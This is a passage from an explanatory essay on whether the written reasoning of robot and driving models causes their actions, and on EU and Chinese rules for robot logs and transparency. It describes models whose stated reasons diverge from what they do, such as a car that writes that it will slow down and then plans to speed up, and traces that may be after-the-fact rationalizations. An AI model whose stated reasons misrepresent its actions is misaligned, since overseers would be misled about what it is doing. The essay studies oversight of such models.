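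Such a gain need not depend on the text the robot writes while working. *ERVLA*, presented in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), was trained on nearly a million recorded runs with written reasoning. During training, its developers randomly switched the reasoning off so that the model also learned to act without it. In use, the robot skips the text, because an early mistake in it can lead to further mistakes in the text and then in the movement. It succeeded in 86.9% of the tasks in LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test with altered cameras, lighting and layouts. Although written reasoning helped to train the robot, an overseer would have none to inspect while it worked.

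The same project tested which kinds of text help. In one comparison, a model without reasoning text succeeded in 19.0% of a difficult set of tasks. The table shows how the rate changed when the model learned to write one kind of text before acting.

| Text | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The goal | −1.2 |
| A list of planned steps | −0.8 |
| An explanation | −1.0 |
| The next movement, in words | +4.1 |
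| Points along the planned path | +4.8 |

The small losses could be due to chance, but the text that helped most was close to a movement command. The higher-level explanation, which an overseer would most like to read, helped only when combined with text about movement. A developer who kept only the text that raised the success rate might end up with a robot that writes "move left and down" without giving a reason.

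### Match between text and action

Wu and colleagues found that their robot often wrote a correct plan and then failed to carry it out. On familiar tasks, one version's plans were always right, and most failures came from the movements. For example, the robot might write that it would pick up the soup but then grasp the cream cheese. Wu and colleagues call this mismatch a lack of faithfulness, but it differs from the problem of the nearer cup, because the plan may well have influenced the movement, which then went wrong for lack of skill.

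Their remedy is to check movements against the plan before the robot makes them:

1. The robot writes the next step of its plan.
2. The policy proposes ten different sequences of movements for that step.
3. A simulator predicts how each sequence would end.
4. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, compares the predicted final picture with a picture from the start of the run and judges whether the step has been achieved.
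5. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

With this check, the robot succeeded in 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. When the researchers changed the background and the camera's position, it succeeded in 45%, more than 17 percentage points above the next best method. The check also makes the text affect the action, because GPT-4o would approve a different sequence if the plan named a different object.

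The third step would be much harder in a real kitchen. Wu and colleagues predicted outcomes with copies of the same simulator that the robot worked in, so the predictions were about as accurate as possible. A robot in a home would need a learned model of the kitchen or a digital copy of it, and either could mispredict how a wet cup behaves. GPT-4o is also given only the first and last pictures, so it could approve a movement that passes a hot pan over someone's hand, and it sometimes misjudges contact between the gripper and an object. If all ten proposals are bad, the check can't select a good one.

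Singhi and colleagues also have a model check proposed actions, but theirs reads the robot's reasons. A small general-purpose model did not improve success, but after they trained it on invented mistakes, such as bringing an apple when the task called for a banana, success rose from 65% to 71%. A checker that read only the text did just as well on these tasks as one that also saw the picture. They suggest that the trace already described the scene well enough. Leaving out the picture would be dangerous in the kitchen, because if the arm wrote that a dirty cup was clean, the checker could not discover the mistake.

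### Reasons on the road

Foutter and colleagues looked for the same kinds of mismatch in driving. They first compared two versions of Alpamayo, a family of NVIDIA driving models that write reasons before planning a path. One version had learned from demonstrations, and the other had also gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and is rewarded for good ones. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed and whether they fitted the picture. The reinforcement-learning version often planned a path closer to the human driver's even when its text was the same or worse. Better driving was therefore only weakly connected with better reasons, though 200 scenes and one annotator are limited evidence.

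They then trained their own driving model to write a scene description, a justification and a manoeuvre, such as "yield", before it planned a path. Five checks compared these parts:

- the scene description with the camera picture
- the justification with the scene description
- the manoeuvre with the justification
- the path with the manoeuvre
- the path with the justification

A trace counted as consistent only if it passed all of them. The table gives the results for about 20,000 scenes in Germany, after training on American roads. The error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's, so lower is better.

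| Training | Error | Consistent traces |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Also rewarded for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Also rewarded for reasons like those of an expert | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Also rewarded for accurate paths and consistency | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Rewarding consistency improved it and slightly reduced accuracy, but more than a third of the traces still failed. The improvement may also be overstated, because Gemini judged the final traces and the program that gave the consistency reward was trained on Gemini's judgements. The driving model was therefore partly learning to produce traces that Gemini would rate as consistent. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check, which is reassuring, but the reward could still reinforce Gemini's errors.

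The last test used 66 street scenes to which Gemini had added a sudden danger, such as a fire or a falling cyclist. The model trained for consistency recognized the danger and responded suitably because of it in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes. In a scene with a cyclist, the model rewarded only for accuracy wrote that it should slow down but then planned to speed up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but steered without braking. A remote supervisor who read only the text would have believed that both cars were responding safely.

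Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a trace that passes every check may still be a rationalization. A model whose text causes its actions should pass the checks, but so could a model that computes the path from the image and separately writes a matching explanation.

### Changing the text

The simplest way to test for causation is to cut the trace short. *Fast ECoT* (2025) describes a robot that writes its reasoning in $N$ steps and then outputs a movement $A$. The researchers forced it to act after only the first $i$ steps, which gave a movement $A_i$, and measured the difference

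$$\lVert A_i - A \rVert_1$$

which adds up how far the individual numbers in the two commands lie apart. If the kitchen arm moves 3 cm left after its full trace and also 3 cm left after writing nothing, the difference is zero and the text has not affected that movement. If it would have moved 3 cm right without the text, the difference is 6 cm.

When the robot had to act before writing anything, the difference was small. According to *Fast ECoT*, this was probably because the robot's model was built from OpenVLA's, which had already learned to act without text. Stopping later in the trace gave larger differences, which suggests that the remaining steps mattered. But a half-written trace is an unusual input, so the robot may have moved differently because the text broke off, not because it lacked a particular fact. In a faster version, which kept writing while the robot moved, the text had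 less influence, probably because it described a scene that had since changed.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared driving models trained with and without written reasoning, camera images and certain background information supplied as text. The models still planned well without the reasoning or even the images, but planned much worse without the background information. The same was true when a separate planner learned from the model's own written reasoning. The researchers concluded that the reasoning was a by-product of training and did not determine the plan.

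*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) argues that comparing a model with one trained without reasons cannot show whether the first model's path depends on its text, because the second may have learned another way to drive. The paper instead edits the text of a trained model and checks whether the path changes accordingly. In a second test, it removes an important object from the camera image and checks whether the text and the path change together.

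### Giving the robot the right reasons

Trinh and colleagues made this kind of change to DeepThinkVLA in ten simulated tasks. They gave the robot an instruction that named the wrong object, such as "turn on the cream cheese box" instead of "turn on the stove". In one condition, the robot wrote its own trace from the faulty instruction. In another, the researchers replaced that trace before each movement with the one the model would have written for the correct instruction and the same picture. The correct instruction could then affect the robot's movements only through the inserted trace.

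| Instruction | Trace | Success in 600 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The robot's own | 97.3% |
| Wrong object | The robot's own | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Replaced with the correct one | 59.3% |

The correct trace raised success by 47.8 percentage points, a little more than half of the drop the wrong instruction had caused. Success rose in all ten tasks, by 10 to 86.7 points. If the text had no effect and success on each task were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of a rise in all ten would be $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. This is strong evidence that the text can cause the robot's actions.

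Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues predicted that success would recover to 5 to 15 points below the normal rate, but it ended up 38 points below. The instruction may still have directly influenced the movements, or the robot may have handled the two contradictory texts poorly. The researchers also inserted the new trace in a slightly different format from the robot's own, and they checked the effect on only one movement. They did not test an empty trace, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from supplying the right text and how much from removing the wrong one.

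An overseer could correct a robot by changing its trace, the text it writes before it acts. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robot's trace was rewritten once per run using people's feedback on its mistakes, and success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. But wrong text can also mislead a robot that has received the right instruction, so a manufacturer that lets owners edit the trace has to control who else can.

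### Why the results differ

The choice of task explains much of why the trace matters more in some experiments than in others. The ten tasks used by Trinh and colleagues all take place in the same scene, so the image fits every goal and the robot needs words to know which one to pursue. In other sets of tasks from the same collection, the scene largely determines what to do, and the content of the trace mattered much less. Driving is more like these other sets, because the lane, the traffic and the car's current speed determine most of what a sensible driver does in the next few seconds. To learn whether the kitchen arm uses its trace, an engineer should therefore put two cups on the counter, because the arm might pick up a single cup regardless of what it had written.

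Models also differ in how closely they connect text and action. DeepThinkVLA writes a new trace before every ten movements and uses that text as input when computing them. The robot in *Fast ECoT* could fall back on skills it had learned before it began writing traces, and ERVLA learned to act without a trace. Reinforcement learning may weaken the connection further if it rewards only the path, because a model then gets no reward for keeping its text consistent with its driving.

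Some of the disagreement arises because the studies tested different things. Foutter and colleagues did not edit Alpamayo's text, so their comparison cannot show that the text has no effect on the model's actions. In their main test, Trinh and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction and then replaced the whole trace, so the result does not show that DeepThinkVLA relies on what it writes about the position of the knob, let alone that the trace determines how hard it grips. A trace can cause the arm to choose the blue cup without causing it to squeeze the cup too tightly.

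### Words between a planner and a movement policy

Developers can also split the work between a model that reasons and a policy that controls movement, and have the two communicate in words. In *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the reasoning model is usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Every few chunks of movement, it receives recent pictures and a table comparing the commanded motion with the actual motion. The robot stands still for the eight seconds or so that the model takes to reply. If the robot is fetching the wrong thing, the model replies with a new instruction, such as to put the milk in the basket. If the hand keeps drifting to one side, it replies with a correction, such as to push slightly to the right.

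Policies do not automatically follow such corrections. When Zhang and colleagues added a random, constant error to the motor commands, a policy alone succeeded in 42% of runs. Attaching the correction to its ordinary instruction lowered success to 16%. They therefore trained the policy with the same picture paired with different corrections, each calling for a different movement. The picture alone could not determine the right movement, so the policy had to use the words. The combined system then succeeded in 84% of runs.

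The reasons that o3 wrote for finished runs gave the model no incentive to rely on the text, because the picture alone might be enough to predict both the text and the action. If developers want a robot's written reasons to influence its actions, it seems promising to train it on examples that vary the text while keeping the picture the same.

Changing the instruction partway through a task caused a different problem. A policy that received the correct task after three chunks of the wrong one completed it in only 7% of runs, because it had never learned to start from the middle of another task. When Zhang and colleagues had the robot open its gripper, retrace its movements and begin again, it completed 91% to 100% of misheard or changed requests. An overseer who reads a new instruction in the log therefore can't assume that the robot was able to follow it.

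A log of these messages would still be valuable after an accident because it would show what the policy had received, and the messages demonstrably affect the robot's movement. It would not show why the planner chose those words, and a planner's own reasoning may be hard to follow. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra in this role, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

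The robot writes no explanation of its individual movements. "Put the milk in the basket" doesn't specify where the fingers close, how hard they press or which way the arm swings. The policy decides all of this inside its network, and several chunks of movement can pass between one message and the next. The experiments of Singhi and colleagues don't cover these movements, because their simulator carries out every chosen action perfectly. If a real arm received the right instruction and crushed the carton, the log would contain a correct message and a bad grip, and an engineer would have to look for the reason in the network's activations.

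## What the law requires to be recorded, and who may see it

An engineer at the robot's manufacturer can search a network's activations if the company agrees, but outsiders depend largely on the law, which determines what a company must store, for how long, and who may ask for it. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) proposed that advanced robots carry a "black box" that records data on everything the machine does, including the logic behind its decisions. It also called for AI systems whose computations can always be reduced to a form that people can understand.

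The resolution was a request to the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, and did not bind manufacturers. A learned policy could hardly have met the second demand, because nobody knows how to reduce its billions of multiplications to a few reasons. If the demand had become law, courts would have had to either interpret it loosely or keep such robots off the market. The paragraph on the black box also did not specify who may read the black box's data.

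The law that followed, the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, requires much less than Parliament had wanted. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) calls it a "limited and conservative fulfilment" of Parliament's wishes. The regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a directive from 2006. It sets health and safety requirements for machinery, which it defines broadly enough to include most robots, although the definition does not rely on the word "robot".

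Mahler notes that the Regulation excludes certain vehicles and household appliances. It may therefore not cover a kitchen arm sold for home use, but it would cover the same arm in a hotel kitchen. The arm discussed below works in a hotel.

### What Annex III requires

The requirements are in Annex III of the Regulation. Five of them bear on what people can find out about a robot.

| Point | What the machine has to store or show | Who gets it | How long | Readable reasons? |
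|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.9 | The software it needs to operate safely, and evidence of changes to its software or configuration | No particular reader, but the list of software must be easy to access | No period given | No |
| 1.2.1, all control systems | A log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale | A national authority that gives reasons for its request | Five years after the upload | No |
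| 1.2.1, "self-evolving" machines | Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | A national authority that gives reasons for its request | One year after collection | No |
| 1.1.6, "self-evolving" machines | What the machine is going to do and why | Operators | No duty to store it | Yes |
| 3.2.4, autonomous mobile machines | Live information on operation, movement and position, with alerts | The remote supervisor | No duty to store it | No |

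The one-year record comes closest to Parliament's black box, but it covers only part of the robot. Suppose the hotel's arm has a separate safety system, a network trained to stop the arm when a person comes too close. If this network fails to detect a cook and the arm hits his shoulder, data on its decision should exist for a year. The learned policy that chooses cups and closes the gripper is not a safety system, so the manufacturer doesn't have to record anything about why the arm picked up a dirty cup.

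The same applies to many dropped cups. Point 1.2.1 also prohibits a machine from dropping anything it is holding, so an arm that drops a heavy pot on someone's foot may well breach the Regulation. But its maker could meet the recording duty without storing any gripper readings, unless a safety system was responsible for the grip.

"Data on the decision-making process" is also a vague phrase. A manufacturer might store only the network's output, such as "no person, 14:05:08". An authority could then confirm that the network had made a mistake but not investigate why. If the manufacturer also stored the camera picture and the exact weights, an engineer could replay the decision to look for the cause. The five-year log helps because it records which version of the safety software the arm had. It's less clear how the law applies to a robot that changes its behaviour by storing experiences while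 its weights stay the same. Point 1.1.9 would require evidence that those experiences had changed only if they counted as part of the robot's "configuration".

The time limits can also leave an investigator with only part of the evidence they need. Suppose the manufacturer uploads new safety software on 1 February 2027 and the arm hits the cook on 1 March. The manufacturer can delete the decision data in March 2028 and the version log in February 2032. An authority that asks in the summer of 2028 could still learn which software was running, but perhaps not what the software had detected.

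Both kinds of record in point 1.2.1 exist "exclusively" to show an authority that the machine conforms to Annex III. This wording may protect people in the kitchen, since it makes it hard for the hotel to justify using the arm's safety data to check how fast its cooks work. But it also makes the records poorly suited to anyone else who wants to learn from the accident. If the authority finds a serious enough fault, it can have the machine withdrawn or recalled. It must keep personal data confidential, and trade secrets too unless disclosing them is in the public interest, so the cook can't count on the authority to give him the file.

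### Telling the operator why

The Regulation's strongest transparency rule is in point 1.1.6, even though that point is about ergonomics. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible manner, "such as what it is going to do and why". Operators include people who install, clean or repair the machine. A waiter who walks through the arm's working area is only an "exposed person", so the rule doesn't require the arm to explain its actions to him.

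Many designs could display what the arm is about to do, but explaining why is harder. The arm could display "blue cup to shelf 2, because cups belong there", which a cook would easily understand, but the text doesn't require the explanation to reflect how the arm actually made its decision. No one has to save what the arm displayed either, so an investigator could receive a year of safety data and still not know what the cook had read before he reached across the counter.

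The annex also accepts that some of its objectives may not be achievable with the current state of the art, in which case the machine must come as close to them as possible. The maker of an arm with a learned policy could rely on this by arguing that nobody can yet say why such a policy closes the gripper at one point rather than another. That argument seems fair for individual movements, but it's weaker for the choice between two cups, because developers can make that choice depend on words that people can read and change.

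The same list of ergonomic principles includes avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which was the kind of job Uber's operator had in Tempe. So a manufacturer that can't explain the arm's policy shouldn't make a cook watch the arm all day instead. The two principles limit each other, because reading a reason before every movement would also take lengthy concentration. A sensible design would let the cook look up a reason when something seems odd and alert him when the arm detects a problem, although most alerts may be false if the arm rarely fails.

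### What a remote supervisor may see and do

Point 3.2.4 applies to autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless forklifts. Where relevant, these must have a "supervisory function" that sends information to a remote supervisor, and the machine must not run while the function is inactive. The supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly. The information must give a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and where, and alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention.

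The supervisor may only stop the forklift, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These orders work only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. Another point requires the forklift to carry out its safety functions by itself, whatever the supervisor orders.

These limits guard well against one kind of accident. When a Waymo car in Austin sent a remote assistant a query about a school bus, the assistant gave a wrong answer. The EU's Machinery Regulation doesn't apply to Waymo's cars, but in a machine built on its principle, a mistaken message wouldn't switch off the protection for people nearby. This works even if the supervisor doesn't know the machine's reasons.

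The duty to alert is less reassuring, because if a forklift mistakes a crouching worker for a box, the supervisor's screen shows no warning. Point 3.2.4 doesn't require a recording of that screen either, so investigators may be unable to tell whether the supervisor missed the worker or never had a chance to see him.

### Does a finished model "self-evolve"?

The one-year record and the duty to explain apply only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Before sale, an independent testing organisation (a *notified body*) also has to assess safety systems whose self-evolving behaviour uses machine learning. But the Regulation doesn't define the phrase, and most learned models stop learning before they reach a customer.

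Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, argues that such frozen models are included because learned behaviour is complex and hard to predict even after the learning stops. Intertek would gain customers if this reading were accepted, but the argument has some support in the text. Annex I refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", which could describe any trained network. If frozen models were excluded, the recording duty would also not cover most of the systems that seem to have prompted it.

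Other parts of the text favour the narrower reading. The annex mentions a machine's "learning phase" and requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise from its "intended evolution" after sale. These passages make most sense for a machine that keeps changing. In ordinary English, too, a network with fixed weights isn't evolving. In 2017, Parliament avoided the problem by making self-learning optional in its description of a smart robot.

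The broader reading, which also covers robots whose models are frozen, fits the purpose of the rules better. An arm's weights are just as unreadable if they never change after it arrives at the hotel, so an investigator needs the record either way. Whether the model is frozen matters more for testing, because tests of a frozen model stay valid for longer. The narrow reading would reward companies for freezing their models, but only by exempting them from the duty to record.

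Official guidance may not settle this in time. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission published a few chapters of its guide in November 2026, while the drafts on AI safety functions still lacked full approval. Even the finished guide will be non-binding, as the Commission confirmed in the draft minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). In a dispute about seat belts at that meeting, member states warned that courts would ultimately follow the legal text, and the same is true here. A cautious manufacturer would keep the record whichever reading it thinks is correct.

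### The AI Act's rules, and how machinery left them

Article 12 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires *high-risk* AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and monitor the system after sale. The company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can request them. Neither these logs nor the Machinery Regulation's one-year record has to contain reasons that people can understand.

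Article 14 is more demanding. Developers have to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. The overseers must also be able to disregard the output, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias. These requirements don't guarantee that overseers can find out why a robot made a particular movement, since someone can interpret "person detected" correctly without knowing what in the picture led to it.

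An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs outside assessment. The hotel arm's person detector would probably have met this test, but the policy that picks up cups probably would not have, because the Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of learning systems only where they ensure safety functions.

In July 2026, the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI stopped Articles 12 and 14 of the AI Act from applying directly to machinery. It moved the Machinery Regulation to a list of product laws to which very little of the AI Act applies. The Commission must now write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, which are rules it adopts itself unless Parliament or the member states' governments object. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

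The main argument for the change is that two laws on the same machine might overlap. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should, in principle, no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The maker of the person detector, for example, would have faced one rule to keep data for six months and another to keep them for a year, but could have met both by keeping one set for a year. Doing two risk assessments and meeting two sets of technical standards would have cost the maker much more.

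Late standards make this worse. Manufacturers who follow an officially recognised standard can presume that they comply with the law, so they want to read the standard before they design the machine. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one such standard for the AI Act had appeared by October 2026, after two missed deadlines. In CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups also feared that other new laws would lead people to interpret the Machinery Regulation's own rules on software changes and the five-year log differently. IBF Solutions reports that industry wanted to postpone these rules to 11 December 2027, when the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products applies. In April 2026 the European Commission foresaw no delay.

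In Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation objected to the Omnibus using the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record exists that would show him or a safety representative whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The confederation argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will transfer the Act's safeguards. It also argues that standards can't fill the gap, because a standard can only explain how to meet a duty that the law contains.

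The unions are right, at least on paper, that the AI Act doesn't duplicate product laws. A recital in the Omnibus says that the Act complements those laws without duplicating them, and lists three provisions that let companies combine their procedures. The unions' complaint about a two-year wait is weaker. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in products to 2 August 2028, the deadline for the delegated acts, so forklift drivers would have waited just as long if machinery had stayed directly under the AI Act.

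The forklift example is also more about access to data than about the AI Act. If the braking system counts as "self-evolving", the Machinery Regulation already requires data on its decisions to be kept for a year, but only an authority can demand that data. Article 12 of the AI Act wouldn't have given the driver a right to see the log either.

The loss of employers' duties is more serious. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, an employer who uses a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs under its control and tell workers before introducing it. Article 26 isn't among the articles that the Omnibus requires the Commission to reflect in the Machinery Regulation. That is understandable, because the Machinery Regulation mainly regulates those who make and sell machines. But the manufacturer may have to design a forklift for good oversight while the employer has no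 duty under either law to provide it. Other workplace safety laws may cover part of this.

### Owners and injured people

Other EU laws let some people ask for data. Under the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, the user of a connected product can demand the data it generates and the information needed to interpret them, if the manufacturer can readily obtain the data. The hotel could use this right to get the arm's motor readings, for example. The right doesn't cover conclusions the manufacturer has drawn from the data, and the manufacturer can sometimes object that the data contain trade secrets. The cook with the injured shoulder probably couldn't use this right, because the user is the hotel, but data protection law lets him ask for pictures of himself.

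He would have a better chance in court. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, put on the market after 9 December 2026. Once an injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in an easily understandable way. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Such a rule would have put pressure on Tesla when it said it couldn't find its crash data.

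A court can't order a company to disclose data it has already lawfully deleted. An injured person has three years to sue, counted from when they learned of the damage, the defect and who was liable, but the Machinery Regulation requires decision data to be kept for only one year. If a cook spends eighteen months recovering before he sees a lawyer, the data could be gone even if he had a strong right to see it. He should ask the manufacturer in writing to preserve the data soon after the accident, but few injured people would know to do this.

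### Different information for different people

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from 2021, grades a robot's transparency from 0 to 5, whereas the laws above mostly either grant access or don't. It sets separate grades for users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, a written guide earns a low level. A higher level requires the robot to explain what it has just done, and a still higher one requires it to explain what it would do in a situation the user describes. For investigators, the level depends on what the robot records, and the higher levels include its decisions and the reasons for them.

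The hotel's arm could therefore score well for cooks and badly for investigators if it explained its actions aloud but saved no records. Separate scores would show buyers this difference and let them require a certain level for each group in the contract. They would also define "comprehensible" in point 1.1.6 more precisely. But a high level for users mainly shows that the robot answers their questions. A buyer would still have to test whether the answers are true, for instance by asking the arm what it would do in a given situation, then creating that situation and comparing what it does with what it said.

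UN rules for automated cars require less and are easier to check. UN Regulation No. 157 applies to cars that can keep their lane by themselves while a driver remains available. These cars must record when the system switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision. For some events, the car also records a reason from a short list, such as the driver turning the steering wheel. National and regional laws determine who may read the data.

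These reasons are readable because engineers wrote the rules for switching the system on and off. They explain why the car handed over control, but not why its software steered left. A log of this kind is still valuable because it is designed to show whether a person or the software was driving, which outsiders couldn't tell from the published data on the Tesla robotaxi crashes. It also takes up very little space and reveals almost nothing about the people in the street.

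### Records that must be deleted

A robot that works among people records their faces, voices and homes, so there are good reasons to delete its logs. For similar privacy reasons, the EU strictly limits the ordinary crash recorders in new cars. They may not store the last four digits of the vehicle's identification number or anything else that identifies the car or its owner, and authorities may use the data only for research and analysis. Researchers can use such data to learn how hard drivers brake before a collision, but the data are much less useful for finding out what happened in one particular crash.

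China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said in December 2026 that it would seek public comment on a plan to develop a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots, according to Global Times (2026). The standard would require companies to get informed consent, encrypt stored biometric data and delete data within specified time limits. All data on a robot would have to be irreversibly erased when it is scrapped, and each robot would carry a unique, tamper-proof identifier.

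These proposals mainly aim to keep people from seeing data they shouldn't. They would not require a robot to explain its movements, but it would have to identify itself as a robot whenever it is switched on. Global Times reports that China expects to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, a scale that makes privacy urgent.

But the robots that investigators most need to examine are often the ones that owners throw away. Suppose a humanoid falls down the stairs and injures a child, and the family scraps the robot the following week. A recycler who followed the rule and erased everything on it would destroy the best evidence of why it fell. Investigators could still use the identifier to learn which robot it was, and perhaps which software it had received, but not what it had sensed on the stairs.

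The ministry still has time to prevent this, because it has only proposed developing the standard. It could suspend the deletion deadlines after any accident that injures someone, and require the recycler to send the last few minutes of data to an independent body before erasing the rest. A few minutes would usually be enough for an investigation and would reveal much less about the family than months of video from their home. Someone would also have to notice the accident, so the robot should automatically mark the data after a hard fall or an emergency stop.
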